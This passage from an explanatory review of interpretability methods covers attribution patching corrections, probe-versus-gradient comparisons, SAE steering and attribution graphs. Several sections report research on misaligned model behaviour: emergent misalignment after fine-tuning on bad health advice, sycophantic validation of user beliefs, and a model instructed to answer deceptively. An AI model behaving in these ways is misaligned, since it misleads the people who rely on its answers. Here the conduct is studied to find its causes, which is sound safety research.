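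*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back through a network. Its rules treat some parts of the calculation as constants. In the saturation example, this method would write $\min(h, 1)$ at $h = 2$ as $h$ × ½ and hold the ½ fixed. With a baseline of 0, the score is then 2 × ½ = 1, which is the real effect. However, the correction depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, moving $h$ from 2 to 1 does not change the output, but the rule gives a score of ½.

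RelP also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals. If one feature feeds both signals, as in $y = h^2$ at $h = 1$, the ordinary score is 2 and the halved score is 1, which again matches the real effect. If two separate features are multiplied, as in the product example, each gets a halved score of ½. These scores add up to the output, but neither equals the effect of removing that feature.

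Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs in eight models. The largest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with patching rose from 0.006 for ordinary gradient scores to 0.956 for RelP. For Gemma 2 2B it rose from 0.910 to 0.952, and for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small it fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. In the largest model, Qwen2-7B, RelP's correlation was only 0.55 to 0.62, depending on the type of component. This was still better than the ordinary score, but too low for RelP to replace patching.

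### Adding curvature

A more direct correction keeps another term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used

$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) \approx \nabla F(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Computing the extra term takes one more backward pass per component. For $y = h^2$ at $h = 1$, the gradient predicts that ablation will lower the output by 2. The curvature term adds 1 back and gives the right answer.

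Most of the curvature came from the network after the component. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based only on the activation function made the estimates much worse.

A curvature correction can't fix the score of every saturated feature. At $h = 2$ the function $\min(h, 1)$ is flat, so its second derivative is zero and the correction adds nothing. Splitting the change into several steps helps, because later steps start where the function is no longer flat. With five equal steps from 2 to 0, the estimated effect is 0.8, while the real effect is 1.

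Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Four of their fourteen combinations of model and task show how much the results varied:

| Model and task | Gradient score | One curvature step | Five curvature steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
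| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia-410M, the two prompts differed so much that a single step overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps made little difference. A correction that nearly eliminates the error on one task may therefore barely help on another.

A curvature term that is large relative to the score can also be a sign that the score is inaccurate. On Pythia-410M, flagging scores where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged scores were that inaccurate. The flags are therefore useful for choosing which scores to recheck, but not reliable enough for rejecting them.

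*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact measurements of a small sample of neurons to correct the other scores. On a single prompt, many errors have the same sign, so the method adds the sample's median error to the unchecked scores. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking only the largest scores.

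Errors also recur across prompts. On factual recall, adding each attention head's average past error to its average score cut the error by 75% to 79% in two models, with no measurements on the new prompts. On the John-and-Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction increased the error by 52%, probably because the sample favoured cases with large scores, whose errors were not typical of the rest.

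### Are single SAE features easier?

The errors for attention heads may overstate the errors for SAE features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on the John-and-Mary task. The ordinary gradient scores had a correlation of more than 0.999 with exact patching, and the curvature term reduced the small remaining error by more than 80%.

A plausible explanation is that patching one feature usually changes the activation vector much less than patching a whole component, and the linear approximation works best for small changes. A few features with large effects may also account for much of the correlation, and the result comes from one small model on one task. Guo and colleagues provide broader evidence from four model-SAE pairs. Gradient scores closely tracked the effects of small steering steps. They also correctly predicted whether ablating a single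 feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of the cases with a nonzero effect.

These results concern the effect of one feature on the final output. Larger steering steps can change an activation far more than ablation does, so scores predict the effects of steering only over a limited range. When a score passes through another feature's encoder, the TopK selection rule can add further errors.

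### When the model compensates

Ablation itself can understate what a component normally does. *The Hydra Effect* found that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. Kramár and colleagues point out that when other components compensate for a patched component, its total effect is low even if its direct effect is large.

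A toy function shows how a gradient score can be too high in this situation. Suppose $y = h + \max(0,\, 0.8 - h)$, where the second term is a backup that contributes only when $h$ is below 0.8. At $h = 1$ the backup is inactive, and the gradient and the score are both 1. Ablating the feature activates the backup, which supplies 0.8, so the output falls by only 0.2. In the saturation example, by contrast, the score was too low.

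Which number is more useful depends on what the researcher wants to know. The score describes the original run, in which the feature supplied the entire output. A researcher who wants to suppress the output by ablating the feature needs the real effect, 0.2, and would have to ablate the backup as well to remove the rest.

If the backup also responds to small changes, the gradient includes the compensation and the score falls. The score is then a fair estimate of the total effect but not of the direct contribution. Kramár and colleagues expect that blocking one layer at a time partly corrects for this, since one of the backward passes leaves out the layer that compensates.

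### Choosing a group of components

Researchers often use scores to choose a circuit, which is a group of components and the connections between them that can reproduce a behaviour without the rest of the model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well different scores select circuits.

The benchmark covers four tasks, including the John-and-Mary task and multiple-choice questions. A method scores every connection in the model, and the benchmark keeps the best ones at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It replaces the signals on the remaining connections with their values from a second prompt and calculates how much of the model's behaviour survives:

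$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. One of the benchmark's two measures is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. This table gives the gap for GPT-2 Small and the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

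| How connections are scored | GPT-2, John and Mary | Qwen2.5, John and Mary | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient score | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Integrated gradients over inputs, which moves the input embeddings step by step from one prompt to the other, performed best on average over both measures. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, it had a larger gap (0.14) than the ordinary gradient score (0.09).

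Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen2.5, since the gradient methods are supposed to approximate it. Redundancy may explain this. In the redundancy example, exact measurements give both features an effect of zero, so a circuit built from the largest effects would omit both, while integrated gradients would give each feature ½ and keep them. Mueller and colleagues also think that single effects may predict joint effects poorly, but they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow, and this may account for some of the gap. A method that learned jointly which connections to keep didn't perform best either. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish how much of the problem is due to interactions.

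Later work has improved on the original ranking. Zhang and Wang found that their multi-step curvature correction beat both the gradient score and integrated gradients over inputs on both measures in five of the six combinations of model and task they tested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP worked well on the benchmark for connections between larger modules in Llama 3.1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports particularly good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. These comparisons mostly concern attention heads and whole MLPs. For SAE features, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP selected circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps and used much less computation,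 but they tested this only on the very small model Pythia-70M.

### An impossibility theorem

Better approximations still leave open what a researcher can infer from a complete division. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Their theorem is about attribution to a model's inputs and has three premises:

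1. The method is complete.
2. The method is linear.
3. The class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Integrated gradients satisfies the first two premises, as does SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. The theorem applies to inferences such as whether slightly increasing an input would raise or lower the output, or whether the model relies on an irrelevant input.

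In the model $y = h$, with an activation of 1 and a baseline of 0, the feature $h$ gets a score of 1. The function $2h - 2h^2$ is 0 at both the baseline and the activation, so by completeness it gets a score of 0. By linearity, adding it to the model leaves the score at 1. If the class of models includes the resulting function, $y = 3h - 2h^2$, then both models have a score of 1, but at $h = 1$ the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −1. A researcher therefore can't tell from the score whether turning the feature up would raise or lower the output.

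Adding more features does not fix this problem for integrated gradients and Shapley values. The bump depends on only one feature, so it adds nothing to the other features' scores, and every score stays the same even though the slope reverses.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that these methods perform at chance on the models people actually train.

### Do the premises hold for internal features?

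The part of the network after an SAE is a function of the feature activations, so the same argument can apply to features, though some of its premises hold better than others.

Setting every feature to zero leaves the SAE's bias and the reconstruction error in the activation vector. Completeness therefore means only that the features' integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the original output and the output when only the bias and error remain. To account for the reconstruction error's effect as well, researchers have to give it its own score.

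Activation times gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It does distinguish the two models in the bump example, with scores of 1 and −1. It has the opposite weakness, because it contains no information about how the output behaves away from the current activation. At $h = 2$ it gives a score of 0 to both $\min(h, 1)$ and a constant output of 1, although ablating the feature removes the entire output of the first and doesn't change the second.

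Integrated gradients and Shapley values are also linear in the output being explained. If the features and baselines are fixed, a feature's score for a logit difference is its score for one logit minus its score for the other.

Richness is the most doubtful premise, because it depends on how much of the network lies after the feature. An early-layer feature acts through many attention heads and MLPs, which can produce complicated functions. After the last layer, only normalisation and a linear step remain, which leaves much less room for bumps. The near-perfect correlations for single SAE features in GPT-2 Small also suggest that real effects are often close to linear over the range of an ablation. Those results were for one feature at a time, so they don't rule out strong interactions within a group.

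Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that researchers define the end task concretely and then test the model directly. They found that running the model repeatedly can outperform complex attribution methods. In the bump example, one extra run at $h = 0.9$ distinguishes the two models, because the output falls to 0.9 in the original and rises to 1.08 in the other.

The same approach works for internal features, because researchers can set an activation to any value and run the rest of the network. Testing whether ablating one feature lowers the output on a given prompt takes one extra run. Testing whether two features are redundant takes three extra runs, two with a single feature removed and one with both removed. Testing every combination of ten features takes 1,023. Direct tests are practical for narrow questions about a few features, but researchers still need scores to choose which features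 to test.

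## Features that accompany a behaviour and features that cause it

Researchers looking for the features behind a behaviour often start by running the model on many prompts, recording which features are active, and keeping those whose activity varies with the behaviour. This method needs no gradients, and its scores are observational, meaning they use only activations and outputs that the model produces without intervention. Common scores are the correlation between a feature's activation and the output, the difference in its average activation with and without the behaviour, and the coefficient of a linear probe, a straight-line formula fitted to predict the output from the activation.

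An observational score can be high for a feature that does not contribute to the behaviour. Suppose most of the harmful requests in a test set are phrased as questions. A feature for question marks will then be active on most of the prompts that the model refuses, even if ablating it would not change any refusals.

The earlier "Turkish" example shows the problem in a real model. Guo and colleagues ranked 39 features for that task with FDFI, a statistical test of feature importance that accounts for correlations among features. The top-ranked feature barely changed the answer when ablated, while the feature that had been suppressing the correct answer ranked only 23rd.

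### Why observation alone cannot settle the effect

Suppose a model's activation vector contains two numbers that are equal on every prompt, and its output is the second number. The output is higher by 1 whenever the first number is, so a probe on the first number has a coefficient of 1. But raising the first number alone doesn't change the output, so its attribution is 0. If another model had the same activations but output the first number, its outputs would be the same on every prompt, but the first number's attribution would be 1. Therefore, no statistic computed from the activations and outputs can distinguish the two models.

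Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to every difference between the observed activation vectors, and let $x_1$ be one of those vectors. For any number $c$, the function

$$F_c(x) = F(x) + c\,v\cdot(x - x_1)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on every observed prompt, because the added term is zero there. Its slope along $v$ differs by $c$ (if $v$ has length 1), and $c$ can be anything. If an intervention moves the activation even partly along such a direction, observational scores fix neither the size nor the sign of its effect.

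This condition held in their experiments, which compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. The differences within a group span at most ten dimensions, and typically more than 99.9% of a steering direction's length lay outside that span. The figure is this high largely because the groups were small. Thousands of varied prompts would cover many more directions, and a researcher who could rule out most alternative functions in advance might also be able to determine the effect. In practice, the researcher has the network and can more easily use one backward pass to compute the slope that the observations don't determine.

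### Three reasons a probe and attribution disagree

Multiplying a probe's coefficient by the average change in the feature gives a prediction about an intervention. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three parts.

Part of the discrepancy comes from curvature. The probe fits a single slope across prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt, and the two differ if the output responds nonlinearly. Another part arises because the probe's slope also includes the effects of anything that varies with the feature, such as related features or activity at other tokens, whereas an intervention changes only the feature. The rest is the covariance between a feature's activation and the model's sensitivity to it, which a product of averages leaves out. This covariance affects ablation, because the size of the change varies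 between prompts, but not steering by a fixed amount.

The table gives a toy example of each, in which the listed activations are equally common. The last column shows the average change the intervention actually produces.

| Source of the gap | Activation | Output | Intervention | Probe predicts | Attribution | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | $h$ = −1 or 1 | $h^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
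| Companions | Two equal numbers | The second number | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven ablation | $h$ = 0 or 2 | $h^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the last row, the attribution is wrong but the probe is right, because its line passes through both observed points and ablation moves the feature from one to the other. A gap between the two predictions therefore doesn't show which is wrong, so researchers have to compare both with real interventions.

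### Testing both against real interventions

Guo and colleagues made this comparison on four models, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, finding antonyms, simple arithmetic and the John-and-Mary task. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. Within each task they compared only prompts with the same answer and length, because a probe fitted across a whole task mostly learns to distinguish answers and prompt lengths.

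The first column of results below is from steering by a fixed amount, and the others are from ablating one feature at a time. FDFI selected all of these features.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Sign of ablation effect correct: gradient / probe | Correlation with ablation effect: gradient / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% / 21% | 0.94 / 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% / 22% | 0.60 / 0.20 |
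| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% / 17% | 0.57 / −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% / 35% | 0.97 / 0.42 |

The probe coefficients were typically about 20 to 35 times as large as the attributions. Noise in the coefficients could produce such a gap by itself, so the researchers simulated the case where the two quantities were equal apart from noise. In every model, all 20,000 simulated medians were larger than the observed one.

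The probes' sign scores are worse than guessing, partly because a prediction of zero counts as a miss. These probes read only the last token, so they predict zero for any feature that is inactive there. The gradient also does better on the correlations, which are a fairer comparison, though they are far from perfect for the two Gemma models. Probes that read an average over all tokens mostly avoided predicting zero, but their predictions were typically 3 to 18 times as large as the attributions.

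Attribution is accurate for small steering steps, and Guo and colleagues also tested larger ones. When they shifted each feature by its highest observed activation, attribution still had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of the FDFI-selected features, and the real effect differed from the attribution estimate by more than half in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times the highest activation, it differed by more than half in 65% to 74% of cases. Demonstrations such as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which held a feature at ten times its maximum, are well outside the range where attribution is reliable.

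The choice of score can change which features a researcher would choose. In 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers checked which scores ranked the feature with the strongest steering response first. For a shift of one standard deviation, attribution did so in all 28, FDFI in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2, compared with about 3 expected by chance. For a shift of one maximum activation, the counts were 16, 3 and 1. At five times the maximum, they were 5, 2 and 3, so attribution's advantage had nearly disappeared.

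Those rankings used the same prompts to compute attribution and to measure steering, which favours attribution. A further test used one set of prompts to choose up to ten features per task and another to measure the effect of ablating them together. Attribution's sets had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They beat FDFI's sets in 23, but the average advantage over FDFI was too uncertain to rule out zero. This test also favoured attribution, because its sets were chosen to maximise the combined effect and so contained features that pushed the output the same way, whereas a set chosen by the size of each correlation can include features that cancel out.

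### Features behind misaligned answers

OpenAI's researchers previously looked for the causes of misaligned behaviour by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. They picked the features whose activations had changed most and steered with each one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe two weaknesses of this approach. The features that change most need not cause the behaviour, so researchers may never steer with the ones that do. The approach also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

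They therefore compared pairs of answers from a single model instead of comparing models, and ranked features by the difference in attribution between the two answers. Correlation could not rank features here, because both answers in a pair follow the same prompt.

One case study used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become misaligned on other subjects too. The researchers collected 35 pairs of answers for this study. The other case study used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In each case, the researchers took the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. For comparison, they also took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one.

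They then steered with every feature on both lists. They subtracted each feature from the misaligned model to see whether the behaviour became rarer, and added it to the aligned model to see whether the behaviour became more common. GPT-5 graded the answers. In both case studies, more features from the attribution list than from the other list could shift the behaviour in each direction, and their average shift was larger.

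This is good evidence for the new procedure as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of attribution. One list comes from comparing two answers from one model, and the other from comparing two models, so the lists differ in more than the type of score.

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both case studies. Its decoder direction was closest to words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it activated most on heated political argument. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Adding it to the aligned models increased misalignment by 53% in the first case study and undesirable validation by 40% in the second, more than any other feature on either list.

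These increases show that the feature can produce such behaviour in a model that doesn't normally show it, but not how much of the misaligned model's own behaviour the feature caused. Steering a model strongly towards incendiary language would probably produce answers that a grader marks as misaligned, whatever had caused the original ones. The feature's high attribution and the subtraction tests are more relevant, because both concern the misaligned model itself. But the attribution is a linear estimate, and subtraction can push a feature below any value it normally takes. A more direct test would be to set the feature to its usual level, sample new answers to the original prompts and count how many are still misaligned.

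### Choosing features to steer with

Researchers usually decide what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it, and then steer with the feature whose description fits the concept they want. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often selects the wrong features. They start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most promotes and compute two scores:

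- The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list.
- The output score measures how probable the tokens on the list become when the researchers amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

In random samples of 100 features per layer from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Many features in between scored low on both, perhaps because they are involved in intermediate computation that neither score detects.

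A feature in layer 8 of one model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Steering weakly with it had no visible effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted the word "hair" and had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

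Discarding features with low output scores improved steering substantially. The average number of promoted tokens per generated text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 without a filter to between 1.1 and 1.4 with the strictest one. This measure is somewhat circular, since a feature's output score also depends on how strongly it promotes those tokens. Arad and colleagues therefore also used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. On Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the combined score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

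Filtering raised the scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over the paper's own unfiltered run. The paper describes a two- to threefold improvement because it compares against the lower scores that AxBench had reported for SAEs. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail the test, so the higher average covers an easier set. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

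The output score comes from a small intervention, and it measures what a feature could do on a prompt where it may normally be inactive. Like the gradient, it is therefore more useful for choosing a feature to steer with than for explaining a particular answer. Other interventions can also filter features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) amplified each feature and chose those that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores were on average 52.5% higher than with the output score, but the researchers tried several subsets of features and kept the best for each SAE, which may account for some of the gain.

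Features with good individual scores don't necessarily form a good group. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking features and found that, with each one, steering stopped improving after a certain number of top-ranked features were included. Beyond that number, features with little or opposite effect outweighed the useful ones.

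### Matching a known direction without doing anything

Researchers who already have a direction for a concept sometimes look for the feature whose decoder direction is most similar to it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether features found this way have any effect. Most of the tests used a toy model that compresses 32 known signals into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two SAEs on this model, a good one with 4 features active per input and a deliberately poor one with 13.

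In the first run, 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matched features were inert, meaning they were never active when their signal was present, so ablating them changed nothing. The abstract reports this as 77% of features that pass the usual threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.90, but only one of the 17 inert features had passed that threshold. In a more tightly controlled rerun that counted only features above the threshold, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one.

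The two inert features in the good SAE matched their signals with similarities above 0.999. The toy model had stored each pair of signals in opposite directions on the same axis. The SAE learned one feature for each axis, and because its activations can't be negative, that feature was active for only one of the two signals. The similarity measure ignores the sign, so it matched the feature to both.

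For the neglected signal, ablation and steering give opposite results. Ablating the feature has no effect because the feature is already off, but steering backwards along its direction strongly raises the signal, with little effect on the others. A researcher who tested the feature only by steering would correctly conclude that it controls the signal. However, the feature would be useless for detecting the signal, and its activity could not explain what the model did when the signal was present.

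These counts come from very small models and few training runs, so they are weak evidence of how common inert matches are in large language models. Bal also tried 83 hand-written concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only 7 had a match above a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those was inert.

### Where observational scores remain useful

Running the SAE on inputs that contain the concept and checking whether the feature is ever active would have caught every inert match in Bal's audit. This check takes very little computation, and there is no point in ablating a feature that fails it.

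Taking activity into account can also repair a poor ranking, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and ranked SAE features by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe and, separately, by the size of the gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

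Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", so the ablations shifted the model's answers toward "False" without making it more honest.

The alignment ranking is limited because it ignores whether a feature is ever active. Tiwari and colleagues also selected features by combining alignment with activation, still without using the gradient. Ablating the top 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 13% for the 16 features common to both lists. Much of the original ranking's weakness therefore came from leaving out activity, which observation alone could correct.

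Correlation is also convenient when the behaviour is hard to express as a target output. The correctness of a long answer, for example, is judged from the finished text and has no simple gradient with respect to the activations that produced it, but it can still be correlated with them. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) recorded feature activations while a model generated answers, selected the feature in each layer that correlated most with success, and then tested the selected features by steering.

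On Gemma 2 2B, this raised accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 52.2% to 55.5% and the rate of refusing harmful requests from 46.6% to 73.8%. On most tasks, it roughly matched or beat selection by two more complicated statistics. But on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, with large differences between runs.

A variant of the method keeps only the features that improve results when amplified. The share kept roughly indicates how often correlation picks out features that help. On Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of the 31 selected features passed for MMLU, but only 5 of 31 passed for the harder MMLU-Pro. Cho and colleagues therefore use correlation to find candidate features and intervention to test whether they work.

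Some uses don't require a causal feature. A monitor that flags false statements needs features that reliably accompany falsehood, and it can work even if ablating those features would leave every statement unchanged. But the association may fail on new kinds of text, so the monitor has to be tested on prompts unlike those used to select its features.

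## Attribution graphs: scores between one feature and the next

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A feature for Texas could have a high attribution score for this answer, but the score wouldn't show what had activated the feature. The model might identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

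To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to know how much a Dallas feature contributed to the Texas feature, and how much the Texas feature contributed to "Austin". In an attribution graph, the nodes are features, input tokens and outputs, and each link has a score for the influence of one node on another.

### The weight of a link

A score between two features uses the same gradient calculation as before, with a different target output. The target is now the later feature's encoder score, the number that the encoder computes before the selection rule determines whether the feature is active. The weight of the link from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is

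$$w_{i\to j} = e_j^\top J\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the earlier layer's activation vector into the resulting change at the later layer. The encoder row $e_j$ contains the weights that the encoder uses to compute the score of feature $j$. The link's score is the link weight times the earlier feature's activation, $f_i\,w_{i\to j}$, which is an ordinary attribution score with a baseline of zero.

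Suppose the Dallas feature has activation 2 and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), the Texas feature has encoder row (0.4, 1), and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1s on the diagonal of $J$ represent the residual stream carrying the vector forward unchanged, and the 0.5 is the effect of the layers in between. Then $J d_i$ is (1.0, 0.8), so the link weight is 0.4 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.2 and the link's score is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4.

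The score of 2.4 is the Dallas feature's contribution to the Texas feature's encoder score, which can change by a different amount from its activation. Suppose other sources add 0.6, so the encoder score is 3.0. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1, the activation is also 3.0. Ablating the Dallas feature lowers the encoder score by 2.4 to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 3.0 to zero.

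### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced graphs that have SAE features as nodes. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They rewrote each activation vector as the sum of its features, the bias and the reconstruction error, which leaves the model's calculation unchanged but lets them take a gradient with respect to every feature. The reconstruction error gets its own node, so the graph also includes influence that the features don't capture.

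Marks and colleagues first estimate each node's effect on the target output and keep the nodes above a threshold. They used integrated gradients with ten steps because ordinary gradient scores were too low in the earliest layers. They then score the links between the remaining nodes. Each link's score is the product of the change in the earlier node, the gradient of the later node with respect to the earlier one, and the gradient of the target output with respect to the later node. This score estimates how much of the effect on the output passes through the link, whereas the formula in the previous section estimates only the effect on the later feature. For links between successive residual streams, the method subtracts any influence that passes through attention or MLP nodes, because those nodes have their own links.

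Marks and colleagues tested the graphs on subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are" after "The parents". On average across four sentence structures, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison is biased towards the feature graphs, because each error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely reduced performance.

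The researchers also annotated a smaller graph by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". One path detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. Another uses features that detect the relative clause's boundaries to carry this information to the end of the clause. The graph has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

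They also used a graph to repair a classifier. They had trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The researchers judged 55 of the graph's 67 features irrelevant to profession and ablated them. On a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the graph contained the features responsible for the bias. However, the repair used only the nodes, so it doesn't show that the links were right.

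### Building a graph for one prompt

To avoid tracing links through MLPs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with transcoders. Their method has four steps.

The first step is to build a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues did this by replacing the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, which had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on 50% of test tokens. The test left out the easiest cases, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but the replacement model is still too inaccurate to study in place of the original.

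The second step corrects the replacement model for one prompt. It adds the reconstruction errors back as constants. It also freezes attention and normalisation by reusing the attention weights and the numbers that rescaled the activation vectors in the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

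Freezing these parts makes every direct connection between features linear. The Jacobian is then exact within the corrected model, and a feature's encoder score is the sum of its incoming links and a bias. In the Dallas example, the links add up to 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0. A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder direction for each layer it contributes to, so its link weight is a sum over those layers:

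$$w_{i\to j} = \sum_\ell e_j^\top J_\ell\,d_i^{(\ell)}$$

The third step is to draw the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a path that leads back to an error node ends there without an explanation. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links.

The fourth step is to prune the graph, keeping only the nodes and links with the most influence on the output. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every link's score and scales each node's incoming links so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled links, then the influence of each node on every other, added up over paths of all lengths, is

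$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose "Austin" receives scores of 3 from the Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for capitals and 0.5 directly from the Dallas feature. Dividing each score by their total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Texas feature itself receives 2.4 from the Dallas feature and 0.6 from an error node, which scale to 0.8 and 0.2 in the same way. The Dallas feature's total influence on "Austin" is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, nearly as high as the Texas feature's 0.6, although its direct link is the weakest of the three. The error node has the least influence, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so pruning would remove it first.

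By default, pruning keeps the top nodes that together hold about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links. For a prompt about an invented acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87 but made the graph much harder to read.

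Because pruning ignores signs, a node's influence doesn't show whether it raised or lowered the output.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

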